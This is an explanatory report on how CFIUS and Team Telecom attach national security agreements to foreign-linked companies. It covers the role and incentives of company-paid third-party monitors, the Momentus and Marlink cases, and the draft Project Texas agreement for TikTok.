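# National security agreements and third-party monitors under CFIUS and Team Telecom

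## How the US government attaches security conditions to foreign-linked companies

When a foreign investor wants a stake in a sensitive American business, the US government can approve the deal, block it, or approve it on conditions. The conditions usually take the form of a contract called a national security agreement or, more broadly, a mitigation agreement. The company promises, for example, to deny its foreign parent access to American customers' data. Two committees of federal agencies negotiate these contracts. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for security risk. Team Telecom, made up of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecommunications companies, on foreign participation in that industry.

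Outsiders can rarely see whether a company keeps such security promises. Some agreements therefore place a third-party monitor in the company. The monitor is an outside firm or person, paid by the company and approved by the government, who reports to the federal agencies responsible for the agreement. The public does not see those reports. How useful is an independent monitor if only the government learns whether the company keeps its promises? The best-known plan of this kind is Project Texas, TikTok's proposal to separate its US data and software from its Chinese parent under outside supervision.

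Third-party monitoring could also be used outside foreign investment, for example to check how AI companies protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that promises to guard its weights cannot fully describe its defences, since that would help a thief, so others have to trust it. A monitor who reports confidentially to the government could check those defences, but the public would still depend on the government to act on the findings.

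### From a filing to a signed agreement

CFIUS was created by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment and coordinate policy on it. Its legal power comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress added in 1988. Section 721 allowed the President to suspend or prohibit a foreign acquisition that threatened national security, and the President delegated investigations to CFIUS. The 1988 text gave the committee no authority to negotiate conditions. It signed some agreements anyway, relying on the government's general power to make contracts, as Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) describes how Congress later wrote the practice into law.

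The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 established CFIUS in statute and gave it express authority to mitigate the risks of a deal. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended the committee's jurisdiction to more kinds of deals and required a compliance plan for every agreement. Each plan must name the agency primarily responsible for checking compliance and explain how and how often it will do so, whether an independent entity will do some of the checking, and what will happen if the company stops cooperating. Energy Department officials told GAO that they write a detailed plan for each agreement, while Homeland Security officials considered the agreement's terms and their internal guidance sufficient to meet this requirement.

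Section 721, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, sets out the deals that CFIUS may review. CFIUS may review any takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business, where "control" means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. It may also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical infrastructure, critical technologies or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a say in certain decisions. Some purchases of land near ports and military sites are also subject to review.

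Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires them for some deals, including certain ones that involve critical technologies. CFIUS can also open a case on its own initiative. The companies may file either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, in which the committee determines whether the law covers the deal and whether the deal poses a security risk. If the risk remains unresolved or the committee needs more time, it investigates for up to 45 more days.

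Nine agencies vote on each deal: the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House offices for trade and science. If they find no unresolved risk, they clear the deal. If they find a risk that conditions can resolve, they clear the deal once the conditions are in place. If conditions can't resolve the risk, CFIUS may refer the case to the President, unless the companies abandon the deal first. The President then has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Little else in the process is public. The law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the companies tell it, including, with some exceptions, the fact that they filed.

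Ninety days is a short time to negotiate security terms for a whole company, so many companies withdraw their notice and refile to gain time. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, companies withdrew 61 of the notices filed that year. In most of these cases, CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Companies refiled 51 of the 61 notices. In seven cases they abandoned the deal, either because CFIUS could identify no measures that would resolve the risk or because they would not accept the measures it proposed. The other three deals fell through for commercial reasons.

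A company that signs a mitigation agreement gets considerable certainty. Once CFIUS concludes a case, the transaction has a "safe harbor", meaning that neither the committee nor the President will normally review it again. The exceptions include a material misstatement to the government and a material violation of the agreement, so a serious breach can, at least in principle, reopen the whole acquisition to review. The agreement also binds later owners of the business until it expires or CFIUS ends it.

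Treasury and at least one other department then act as monitoring agencies, checking that the company keeps its promises. They rely on the company's own reports, visits and, in some cases, an outside monitor. The committee can impose penalties for violations.

### What the law demands of an agreement

Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS may accept an agreement only if it determines that the agreement "resolves the national security concerns" of the deal. In deciding this, it must consider whether the agreement is reasonably calculated to be effective, to let the company comply in a way that others can verify, and to allow effective monitoring and enforcement. The committee's public account of the test is slightly stricter. It presents these three qualities as findings CFIUS must make before using its authority, rather than as considerations, and adds that other laws must fall short of dealing with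 the risk.

The words "reasonably calculated" are important because the committee uses them to judge an agreement's design on the day it signs, before anyone knows how the company will behave. Suppose a company promises that no engineer at its foreign parent will read American users' messages. At signing, the committee can assess only whether somebody will be able to see who opened the messages and understand the records. If nobody will, the promise should not meet this standard. An outside monitor can help an agreement meet it, because the monitor may have technical skills and spare staff that the agencies lack. A weak monitor therefore does more damage than a weak clause, since the government may have relied on the monitoring when it approved the deal.

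Section 721 also allows CFIUS to impose conditions only to mitigate a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If two American companies store hospital records with poor security and a foreign fund buys one of them, CFIUS can require that company to restrict who sees the records, to address the risk created by the purchase. It has no authority over the other company, however easily a foreign intelligence service could break in. It also has no authority over an AI developer that protects its model weights badly but has taken part in no foreign deal. Section 721 regulates investment in companies and gives the government no general power to supervise how American companies protect their secrets.

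### Team Telecom and the FCC licence

A Team Telecom review begins with a licence, whereas a CFIUS review begins with a deal. For more than 20 years, according to the Department of Justice, Team Telecom was an informal process through which interested agencies advised the FCC on foreign ownership. It had no official rules, timelines or public leadership, as the law firm Locke Lord (2020) recounts, and critics complained that reviews took far too long.

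President Trump formalized the process on April 4, 2020, through the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020), which created a three-member committee. The Attorney General chairs it, the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members, and a longer list of officials advises them. When the FCC refers a licence application, the committee has 120 days for an initial review. If its standard conditions would not deal with the risk, it may take another 90 days for a secondary assessment. The initial review period starts only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, so the total wait can be longer. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for every case.

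After its review, the committee tells the FCC that it has no objection, recommends refusing the licence, or recommends granting it only if the applicant complies with mitigation measures. To recommend refusal or conditions, it needs credible evidence of a risk to national security or law enforcement. The FCC decides whether to follow this advice. An agreement between a company and Team Telecom gains its force when the FCC makes compliance a condition of the licence. A company that breaks its commitments to the Justice Department then also violates its licence, and the FCC can act against it.

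Marlink, a satellite operator, is the clearest example. Its licence depended on an agreement to get Justice Department approval before giving foreign employees access to US communications infrastructure or customer information, but it failed to submit at least 186 employees for vetting. In January 2026 the FCC announced a settlement in which Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 and carry out a compliance plan. The law firm White & Case notes in *FCC announces first-ever Team Telecom enforcement* (2026) that the FCC had usually responded to severe security concerns by revoking the licence.

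China Telecom's American subsidiary faced that harsher remedy. It had operated since 2007 under authorisations that depended on a letter of assurance, a short form of mitigation agreement. In April 2020 federal agencies, including Team Telecom's, recommended that the FCC revoke them. Caroline Brown, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring and a former Justice Department official, points out that non-compliance was central to their case. The agencies had found that the company breached at least two of the letter's five provisions, including one that required it to take all practicable measures against unauthorised access to US records. Brown adds that many such letters make a breach of any condition sufficient grounds for ending the licence.

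Team Telecom can vote by majority to reopen any existing licence it has reviewed, look for new risks, and recommend that the FCC add conditions or revoke the licence. It can do this even if the licence holder has broken no promises. CFIUS mostly lacks this power. Once CFIUS has cleared a company's deal, the safe harbor protects the company from such a review.

### What companies promise

GAO groups the risks behind CFIUS agreements into four categories: the supply and integrity of products the government buys, data security, a property's proximity to sensitive sites, and the transfer of technology abroad. The conditions vary more than the risks, and the table shows the main kinds that CFIUS lists for 2025. Examples marked with an asterisk come from agreements that GAO read, and the rest are illustrations.

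| Kind of condition | Plain example |
|---|---|
| Limits on sharing technology | A chip designer may not send its blueprints to its new parent |
| Limits on who has access | Only approved staff may open a database of US customers |
| Separate networks | The parent's employees cannot log in to the US company's systems |
| Location | Servers stay in the United States unless the government agrees to a move |
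| Control of communications | A written policy governs what the US company may tell its foreign acquirer* |
| Security personnel | The company must nominate a security officer within 14 days, for the government to approve* |
| Approved suppliers | Only authorised vendors may supply certain equipment |
| Continued supply | A manufacturer keeps selling a part to the military for a fixed number of years |
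| Limits on ownership | The investor needs approval before it increases its stake |
| Outside checks | A monitor inspects the replacement of certain software and reports on it* |
| Divestiture | The foreign owner sells all or part of the business |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon whether a server is in Virginia. A record of who opened which customer file is of little use unless someone reviews it regularly and can recognize a suspicious entry. It is harder still to establish whether a manager takes instructions from the parent company in a private call. Continuous monitoring makes most sense for promises about daily conduct, which are also the easiest for a monitor to get wrong.

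Many national security agreements do not require the company to hire an outside monitor or auditor. Eight of the 19 that GAO examined did, though GAO warns that its sample does not represent agreements in general.

### How many agreements are in force

According to GAO, CFIUS had about five active agreements at the end of 2000. The number barely changed until 2003, then rose, and it roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2022 to almost 230. GAO's figures include orders and conditions that CFIUS imposed as well as agreements that companies signed. Treasury officials attributed the growth after 2007 partly to a law passed that year, and the growth after 2015 to a rising number of filings. CFIUS was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions at the end of 2024 and reported 234 at the end of 2025.

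New cases requiring mitigation fell more sharply than the total. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), CFIUS required mitigation agreements before clearing 35 cases in 2023, or 21 percent of distinct notices, and 16 in 2024, or 8 percent. For notices filed in 2025, the number was 15, or about 7 percent. CFIUS ended 25 agreements and conditions in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

Current policy favours fewer and shorter agreements. The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), which President Trump signed that February, promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from adversary countries, including China. It also said that agreements in general should consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. The memorandum cannot explain the drop in 2024, which came before it. But its policy weighs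 against long-term monitors, who are almost by definition a lasting expense for the company. Most older agreements have no end date and stay in force until CFIUS decides, case by case, that the threat has passed.

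## How a third-party monitor is chosen, paid and heard

Most mitigation agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many rely on a third-party monitor. GAO had better access and read 19 agreements for its 2024 review. They came from the five agencies that manage the most agreements: the departments of the Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. GAO chose four agreements at random from each agency except Treasury, two from before the 2018 reform of CFIUS took effect and two from after. From Treasury, it chose two older agreements at random and selected one newer one.

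Seventeen of the 19 agreements required the company to hire compliance staff who met set criteria. In one, the security officer had to be a US citizen with no other nationality, live in the United States, and be able to qualify for a Secret-level clearance. Sixteen agreements gave the government a right to enter and inspect. Eleven required particular policies or procedures, such as a security plan for systems that held protected data. Only eight required an outside auditor or monitor. The sample is not representative. For example, it includes as many agreements from the Energy Department as from the Defense Department, which manages more than any other agency. Within the sample, though, the system relied mainly on the company's own staff, and outside firms supplemented them.

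Some agreements need little monitoring. Four in the sample protected the supply of a product, and all four relied on general promises to keep making the product and to warn the agencies of certain developments, such as a change in production. Defense officials told GAO that checking such an agreement might simply mean verifying that the company still makes the product. The five agreements about data security generally added technical restrictions on the data, which take far more work to check.

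### The four roles

An agreement can create up to four jobs for people who check compliance. Momentus, a California company that builds vehicles to move satellites between orbits, had to fill all four and described them in its annual report for 2021. The Defense Department had raised concerns about the company's foreign ownership. Law Insider's *National Security Agreement* (2021) reproduces the opening of the resulting contract. The parties were Momentus, its Russian co-founder Mikhail Kokorich, other investors, and the departments of Defense and the Treasury, which were the monitoring agencies. The investors sold all their shares back to the company on the day of the agreement, but the monitoring continued.

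| Role | Who employs it | Whose interests it should serve | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security director | The company, as a member of its board | US national security, alongside a director's ordinary duties to the company | Board decisions, senior appointments, important contracts |
| Security officer | The company, as a member of staff | US national security, alongside an employee's ordinary duties | Daily operations, staff, requests for access, incidents |
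| Third-party monitor | An outside firm, under contract to the company | The monitoring agencies' | Records, systems and staff, continuously |
| Third-party auditor | An outside firm, under contract to the company | The monitoring agencies' | Evidence of compliance over a defined past period |

The agencies can approve or reject the candidates for all four roles. The security officer and the security director are in a more awkward position than the other two because they work for the company but are supposed to put the country's security first. CFIUS says publicly that they should stay in frequent contact with the monitoring agencies and be available to meet them without other company representatives present. In those meetings, a security officer can describe a problem that the chief executive would rather fix without telling the agencies. CFIUS also expects both to do what they reasonably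 believe serves US national security, and not to advise the company on matters where the advice could conflict with their duties under the agreement.

They should also tell the agencies promptly if their duties conflict with another position they hold in the company. For example, a security officer who also runs the computer department would have to report that department's failures, for which they are responsible.

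Within Momentus, the security director could remove and replace officers and employees, approve all new board members, and end certain contracts that gave outsiders access to technology. The security officer reported to the director and ran daily compliance. The outside monitor investigated the background of everyone with access to protected information, systems or facilities, and reported regularly and directly to the agencies. The company's summary lists no power for the monitor to stop anyone from acting, so the monitor's influence depended on what the agencies did with its reports.

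### From the clause to the contract

A clause in the mitigation agreement sets the monitor's task, and these clauses vary considerably. One that GAO read required an initial audit and let the agencies demand further audits each year. The software-replacement agreement gave its monitor a much narrower task. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that CFIUS uses monitors and auditors particularly where a case has a high public profile or carries more risk because of the sensitivity or volume of the data or the foreign investor's level of activity. The Justice Department has a similar policy for its CFIUS and Team Telecom agreements. It expects companies to verify their compliance independently and may impose monitors in specialized industries such as technology, according to the law firm Wiley in *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*.

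*Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (Cook, Levesque and Shahid, 2021) gives the most detailed description of the monitor's job. Cook, Levesque and Shahid work as monitors at Ankura, a consulting firm, so they have a commercial interest in presenting monitors as useful, but they're candid about some practical problems. For example, agreements could define the monitor's role and required qualifications in more detail. If the clause is vague, the company, the monitor and the agencies have to settle these points after the deal has closed, when the company wants to get on with business.

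The company then nominates a firm. The monitoring agencies can review the firm's qualifications and approve or reject it, and Treasury has internal guidance for this decision. The process for security officers and directors includes an interview, and the Energy Department has written a script for it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation helps the agencies vet personnel, vendors and policies.

The power to reject a monitor gives the agencies less control than choosing one would, because the company decides whom to propose first and will naturally prefer a firm it expects to get on with. Defense officials told GAO that agreements often give the agencies a set period to review such proposals, and that an agency that misses the deadline risks losing its chance to object. The deadlines fall in the first months of an agreement, when the agencies have the most work to do, including approving policies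 and staff.

Once the agencies approve, the company and the monitor sign a contract. The government is not a party to it and does not pay the monitor. At Momentus, this contract was a separate monitoring agreement, and the monitor is not listed as a party to the national security agreement. The monitor's access, reporting duties and other details of its job therefore depend heavily on a contract with the company it watches.

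When a company hires an independent entity to monitor compliance, Section 721, as published by GovInfo, requires CFIUS to prevent a conflict of interest by ensuring that the monitor "owes no fiduciary duty to the parties". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, as a lawyer must for a client. Without this rule, a monitor might argue that loyalty to its client prevented it from reporting a breach. The wording seems broad enough to cover auditors too. The rule removes a legal obstacle to candour, but the monitor still has a financial interest in keeping its client.

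### The monitoring plan and the monitor's access

According to Cook and colleagues, the monitor begins by meeting the security officer and senior managers, then the heads of departments such as computing and personnel, and then the business teams. It uses these meetings to learn how the company works and which risks are most urgent. Over the following weeks and months it writes a monitoring plan, and the agencies can comment on it.

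The plan turns each promise in the agreement into something a person can test. Suppose a company has promised that only approved staff will open a customer database. The monitor lists the controls meant to ensure this: a written policy, staff training, a procedure for granting access, and software that blocks everyone else. It then decides how to test each control and how often, from once to weekly. Cook and colleagues say a plan should establish whether the controls work as intended and whether they cover every route by which a breach could happen. The second question is harder, because the software that guards the database may work perfectly while an engineer copies the same records from a backup that nobody listed.

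The agreement and the plan determine what the monitor can examine. Cook and colleagues describe monitors who review source code, search electronic messages for prohibited data transfers and, with the company's permission, try to break into buildings and networks. They recommend a team over a single prominent individual because the work needs computer specialists and investigators as well as people who know the industry.

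For routine tests, the monitor agrees with the security officer on which controls to review, obtains the evidence and records its observations. This is efficient, but the company usually knows what the monitor will look at next, so it would have time to alter the records if it wanted to hide something. Unannounced tests would make this harder, as would giving the monitor direct access to the computer logs so that it doesn't have to ask the company for copies.

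The agencies also check companies themselves, though they too give notice, and they agree an agenda with the company before a site visit. During the visit they can inspect records and systems and interview both managers and ordinary employees. They often bring their own experts, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists, and the monitor may join them. After one visit, the agencies told the company to update a policy and its training. CFIUS reports that the agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, or about one for every six agreements and conditions in force, so most companies probably had none that year. The agencies depend on the reports they receive to learn what happens between visits.

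### Routine and urgent reports

The company reports routinely to the agencies, the security officer may also file reports, and the monitor writes to the agencies directly on a schedule. The agencies can then compare the reports. If the company says it has removed a former owner's access to its network but the monitor finds the owner's user accounts still open, the agencies can see that something is wrong.

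Cook and colleagues recommend regular briefings for the company on the monitor's findings, schedules and the next tasks. When the company falls behind on a task, they advise the monitor to help it catch up or find another way to reduce the risk, and to tell the agencies about any material delay. This may well fix problems faster than a formal complaint would. But it also leaves the monitor to judge which delays are material, and a monitor that works with the same managers every week may become too patient with them.

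Momentus had to ensure that its security director reported any actual or potential violation to the agencies and the monitor within 24 hours of discovering it. Because the rule covered potential violations, the company could not wait until it was sure. But the 24 hours ran from discovery, so a careless company that noticed a violation late would also have longer to report it. If Momentus failed to comply with certain requirements of the agreement, it could owe the government $100,000 a day, up to $1 million for each breach. These were large sums for a company with 118 employees and little income.

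After a report, the security officer usually investigates what happened and the monitor then assesses the officer's work, according to Cook and colleagues. The monitor investigates instead if the officer cannot or should not, or if the company refuses. The agencies can also bring in another firm. Defense officials told GAO that after one serious violation, they worked with the company to engage an outside auditor to measure the violation's extent, and asked the company to preserve its records.

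### What follows from the company paying

There is a good practical case for making the company pay. The foreign investment created the risk, so it seems fair that the companies involved should pay to monitor it. Under Section 721, CFIUS must also check compliance without needlessly diverting resources from reviews of new deals, and outside monitors help it do that. Treasury officials told GAO that companies benefit from the monitors' expertise too.

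The arrangement nevertheless gives the monitor mixed incentives. The company pays the monitor, which also needs other companies to nominate it in future, and a reputation for harsh reports might bring it fewer nominations. The agencies must also approve the monitor each time, so a reputation for missing breaches might cause it to lose its business altogether. The need for approval should keep monitors honest, but only to the extent that the agencies find out which breaches a monitor missed.

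Giving advice, like money, can make a monitor less impartial. Cook and colleagues describe a monitor who coaches the company, helps it choose suitable controls, supplies model policies, and then tests whether the controls work. Such a monitor is partly checking its own advice, and may be slow to conclude that a control it recommended was bad. An auditor new to the company would have less reason to defend those controls.

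The monitor may argue the company's case to the government. Cook and colleagues see this as an advantage of the role, for instance when a company wants to change how it meets a term of the agreement. *Successful CFIUS Monitorships*, an earlier Ankura article by Cook, Banerji and Klemencic, describes the monitor as an "honest broker" who needs the trust of both the government and the company. Trust does improve access, because employees will tell a trusted monitor things they would hide from a hostile one. But a broker tries to find terms both sides can accept, and the agencies sometimes need a monitor who will simply report that the company broke the agreement.

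The main safeguards are the legal bar on a fiduciary duty and the agencies' power of approval, but some agreements also address conflicts of interest. CFIUS's annual report lists, among the measures adopted in 2025, terms to ensure that potential conflicts involving monitors, auditors, security officers and security directors "do not arise or are disclosed" to the monitoring agencies. If a term required only disclosure, a monitor whose parent firm also sold tax advice to the monitored company could continue unless the agencies objected. Disclosure helps only if an official reads it, understands how the conflict could affect the monitor's reports and is willing to insist on a replacement.

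A separate auditor can catch what the monitor missed, but the company pays the auditor too, and the two jobs are not always separate. Momentus had to appoint both a monitor and an auditor, yet its annual report says the monitor would carry out the audits. Site visits are the only check that does not rely on a firm the company pays, and they are infrequent.

None of these safeguards changes who selects and pays the monitor. CFIUS could choose the firm itself and bill the company for the work. The monitor would have less reason to please the company, but the agencies would have to spend time finding suitable firms and would lose some of the company's knowledge of its own technical needs. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the present system distorts monitors' findings, because the reports and the agencies' opinions of them are confidential.

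### An invented example: a database opened from abroad

Imagine an American company that stores hospital records and has a foreign parent. Its mitigation agreement allows only approved staff in the United States to open the patient database. The agreement also provides for a security director, a security officer and a monitor, and has the same 24-hour rule as the Momentus agreement. One evening, an engineer in the parent's office abroad opens the database with an old password and reads several hundred records while trying to fix a fault.

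If the software keeps no record of who opens the database, probably nobody will learn of the access unless the engineer mentions it to a colleague. If it keeps a record and sends an alert, an analyst at the American company sees the alert the next morning. The analyst should tell the security officer, who should tell the security director. The director must inform the agencies and the monitor within 24 hours.

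The news can stop at any of these steps. The analyst may know the engineer, assume that the repair was authorised and close the alert. The security officer may want to find out more before alarming anyone, although the rule covers potential violations and does not allow for the delay. The security director may face a chief executive who is about to sign a large contract and would like the report to wait a few days. CFIUS expects the officer and director to meet the agencies alone, which helps here because either can raise the matter without the chief executive present.

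The monitor provides a second chance to catch the entry. If its plan includes a monthly review of the access records, it may find the entry three weeks later, ask why nobody reported it and tell the agencies directly. But if the plan only requires the monitor to confirm that the list of approved staff is up to date, it will find nothing wrong, because the list is accurate and the engineer was never on it. An auditor might find the entry a year later if it happened to examine that month, or officials might find it on a site visit.

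A mistake in the company's list of approved staff would be even harder to find. If the company had wrongly approved the engineer, the software would record an ordinary visit by an authorised user and send no alert. Something similar happened at Marlink. Regulatory and Compliance reports that the FCC blamed the failure to vet foreign employees there on an "inadequate screening procedure". A monitor could catch this kind of error by comparing the list with the government's own approvals, but somebody has to think to include this simple check in the plan.

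Even if everyone at the invented company does their job, the report goes to the monitoring agencies, which decide whether to demand a repair, seek a penalty or do nothing. The monitor would not tell the patients that anyone had read their records.

### How the appointment ends

Most agreements have no end date, so a monitor's job can last for years. Treasury and the lead monitoring agency must review each agreement periodically, and may end it if, for example, the foreign owner has sold its stake or the company has stopped making the technology the agreement protected. Officials told GAO that it was unclear what evidence would justify ending an agreement, and that requests to end one typically took many months.

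When investors left Momentus, a neutral party held part of the payment for their shares in escrow until an outside auditor had done an early check of their compliance and the agencies had let 15 days pass without objecting. This gave the investors a strong reason to cooperate even after they no longer owned any of the company.

The agreement lasted about two and a half years. In January 2024, Momentus (2024) announced that it had met all the requirements and that CFIUS had ended the agreement. Its chief security officer, Jason Garkey, said that third-party monitoring had continued throughout, to assess whether the measures worked and to build a record of performance. The company wanted that record because it could help persuade the agencies to release it from the agreement. A monitor, however, loses a source of income when an agreement ends, so it may have a reason to keep finding work to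 do. The agencies have to watch for this as well as for leniency.

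## What Project Texas would have put inside TikTok

TikTok's agreement with CFIUS is one of the few that outsiders can read, because a late draft, dated August 23, 2022, entered the court record in June 2024. TikTok was then fighting a law that would force its sale or ban it. The agreement never took effect, but the draft shows clause by clause how a foreign-owned company, its contractors and an outside monitor would have watched one another. TikTok built much of Project Texas, its plan for carrying out the agreement, without waiting for the government to sign.

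The other main accounts of the plan are two articles based on TikTok's own briefings. *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) describes the company's presentation to academics and think-tank researchers in January 2023. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) covers a May 2024 briefing on how much of the plan was in place by then. The university center that Perault directed had received funding from TikTok.

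### From a merger to a draft agreement

In November 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, merged one of its subsidiaries with Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok in the United States. CFIUS received formal notice of the deal only in May 2020. Because CFIUS had never cleared the deal, no safe harbor protected it, and CFIUS could still review it two and a half years later.

On July 30, 2020, CFIUS told ByteDance that it had found no measures that would resolve the security risks, and it referred the case to President Trump, who issued two orders that summer. One banned TikTok, but a federal court struck it down and the Biden administration later replaced it. The other, issued on August 14, prohibited the Musical.ly acquisition and required ByteDance to give up the assets and user data that supported TikTok in the United States. ByteDance challenged that order in November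 2020 in a federal appeals court, which put the case on hold while the two sides negotiated.

ByteDance started from a weak position because it was asking the government to reverse a decision, whereas most companies negotiate conditions before the government decides. According to company officials and press reports that Perault and Sacks cite, the talks dealt with three risks: that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data, that it could influence what they watched, and that weaknesses in TikTok's software could let intruders in.

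By August 2022 the parties had a long, detailed draft that still had blanks for the names of the monitoring agencies and some deadlines. The government never signed it, mainly because officials did not trust ByteDance to comply.

### A separate company for the sensitive work

The main feature of Project Texas was a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), which TikTok set up in July 2022. It would employ everyone who handled Americans' data, worked on the software and internal systems behind the US app, or moderated content for US users. It would also have its own lawyers, engineers and personnel department. Marketing and public policy staff, who did not need user data, would stay outside USDS.

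ByteDance would still own USDS through TikTok Inc., its American company, but the draft barred ByteDance from trying to influence how USDS was run, except where the agreement allowed. Three security directors would make up the whole USDS board. Each had to live in the United States, hold only U.S. nationality, have or qualify for a security clearance, and have no past or present ties to ByteDance. TikTok would nominate them, and the monitoring agencies would have 21 days to object.

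Company directors normally owe duties to the company and its owners. Under the draft, USDS's directors would have owed fiduciary duties only to the monitoring agencies and to USDS itself, and would have had to put US national security first, "as determined by" the agencies. TikTok Inc. would have negotiated their pay, but it could not have cut that pay during their term to punish them, or dismissed them without the agencies' agreement. The agencies could have ordered the removal of a director who had seriously failed in the job, and the company would have had two days to comply.

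The parent company kept some important powers. USDS's board needed its consent to enter a new line of business, adopt a budget outside the parent's limits, or change the fees or service levels in its contract with Oracle, the American cloud company that would host the app. The board also needed consent to admit fault or noncompliance on USDS's behalf, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of USDS's security officer to report any actual or potential violation within a day. A company lawyer could have argued that the officer was allowed to report the facts but not to concede that they amounted to a breach.

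TikTok told its guests that everyone at USDS would be a US citizen or hold a green card, and that the government could run checks on any candidate and reject them. The draft focused on the riskier groups, letting the agencies object to senior managers and to staff transferring from ByteDance who were not US citizens living in the country. USDS would also need the agencies' consent to hire anyone who had worked for ByteDance in the previous year, and ByteDance could not take back a USDS employee for a year without their consent. An engineer who hoped to return to ByteDance soon would have had a reason to do it favours.

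Staff at TikTok and ByteDance could still have talked to each other. The draft required a log of their electronic communications for auditors to inspect, but the log would not have captured in-person conversations. TikTok needed some contact with ByteDance, which would keep writing most of its software. Improper instructions could have been passed along in the same exchanges, and auditors would have had to spot them among many ordinary work messages.

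### How data could leave

Oracle, the "trusted technology provider" in the draft, would host the American version of TikTok in its own cloud and monitor everything that crossed the boundary around USDS.

The draft defined protected data broadly enough to include a user's private messages, search history, location, time spent watching each video, and typing rhythm. Data with names removed was still protected. The draft required protected data to stay in the United States in Oracle's cloud, although USDS staff in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could access it through Oracle's systems. ByteDance could not access it without the agencies' consent or a specific exception.

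A completely closed boundary would have cut American users off from the rest of TikTok. Suppose a woman in Ohio posts a public dance video and a viewer in France likes it. The video has to leave the United States, along with some information linking the like to it. Any message she sends the viewer also leaves. If she later deletes the video, an instruction has to go abroad to delete the copies there. TikTok said CFIUS had vetted these categories, which it called public data, interoperability data and safety tools. The record of what else she watched that evening should have stayed in the United States.

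The draft allowed further exceptions:

- engineering and business measurements, in formats listed in annexes
- records of purchases made through the app, generally for up to a year
- data that professional video makers chose to share to promote their work
- scrambled versions of usernames, phone numbers or email addresses, used only to decide whether to send someone to the American system
- certain protected data that selected ByteDance or TikTok staff needed for legal matters or emergencies, which they could view only in an environment that Oracle controlled and could audit

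ByteDance could also receive public videos and comments faster and in larger volumes than an ordinary internet user could. This was probably necessary to run a worldwide service. But a large enough collection of public posts can reveal a lot about a person, and the draft's limits on reports about public data would not have stopped ByteDance from analysing the posts itself.

Oracle would use automated checks and human reviewers to look for improper transfers. It would sample the traffic and investigate further if a sample broke the rules. It could block any exchange with ByteDance's other systems that it considered unexpected or unauthorised. It would have to report serious cases to the monitor and the agencies within a day of confirming them.

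Data might also leave by a route nobody was watching. On request, USDS had to supply evidence that the exempt files contained no protected data and that the approved gateways were the only way out. The evidence had to include logs, a review of the system's design, and staff interviews. This check would have relied heavily on the engineers who drew the system's diagrams knowing about every connection.

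### How code could get in

Guarding the data would achieve little if ByteDance could send in software that secretly copied it. The draft left ByteDance with the exclusive right to change the source code it supplied (the human-readable instructions for a program), so Oracle had to inspect what ByteDance wrote.

ByteDance would supply the code, with a list of its components, through "transparency centers", secure sites where Oracle could read the code without taking it away. Oracle's engineers would look for malicious code and security weaknesses, using whatever tools they chose. A separate source code inspector would also examine the code. Then only USDS and Oracle would compile it into a program that a computer can run. If ByteDance had compiled the code, it could have shown the inspectors one version and released another.

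The last step was a digital signature, an electronic seal that a computer can verify. According to Perault and Sacks, Oracle would sign the code once it passed inspection, and software without the signature could not run. Oracle would also deliver updates to the Apple and Google app stores.

The draft was less strict than this account suggests, because Oracle could inspect the software on TikTok's servers up to 30 days after it went into use. Oracle had to finish inspecting updates to the phone app before users received them. The signature on server software covered the list of components, so it showed where the code had come from but did not prove that anyone had finished checking it. The recommendation system, which picks videos for each user, ran on those servers, so ByteDance could have changed what Americans saw for several weeks before Oracle had to complete its review.

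The delay had a practical reason. Large internet companies change their server software constantly, and a full inspection before each change could have made TikTok very slow to fix faults. The parties seem to have accepted some risk to keep the service working.

Under the draft, Oracle would have had to report a critical security threat to USDS, CFIUS and the monitor within one business day of discovering and validating it. At Momentus, the deadline ran from discovery, without waiting for validation. The draft had a stricter rule for suspected malicious code. Oracle would have had to tell the agencies and the monitor before it told ByteDance, and could have blacked out parts of the report that ByteDance eventually received. This would have given the government a chance to investigate before anyone at ByteDance could hide evidence.

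### Checking what users see

Manipulation of a recommendation system is much harder to detect than theft of a file. If Americans see few videos about a Chinese political scandal, someone may have interfered, or the system may have learned to show fewer such videos because most users skip them.

The draft required Oracle to test whether the recommendation software worked as documented and whether TikTok's systems for promoting and removing videos followed its published policies. Oracle and the monitor would have had to report any material mismatch to USDS's security directors within a day of confirming it. A panel of at least three outside experts on subjects such as free speech and foreign influence would have advised on content policy, and the monitor could have reviewed human moderators' decisions to exclude videos.

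However, a formal finding against TikTok could not rest "solely on outcome-based evidence". Even if a study showed that a subject was strangely rare on the app, investigators would also have needed to find a mismatch between the software and its documentation. This would have protected TikTok from penalties for its users' tastes, but a subtle bias might have avoided a finding if the documentation was vague enough to allow it.

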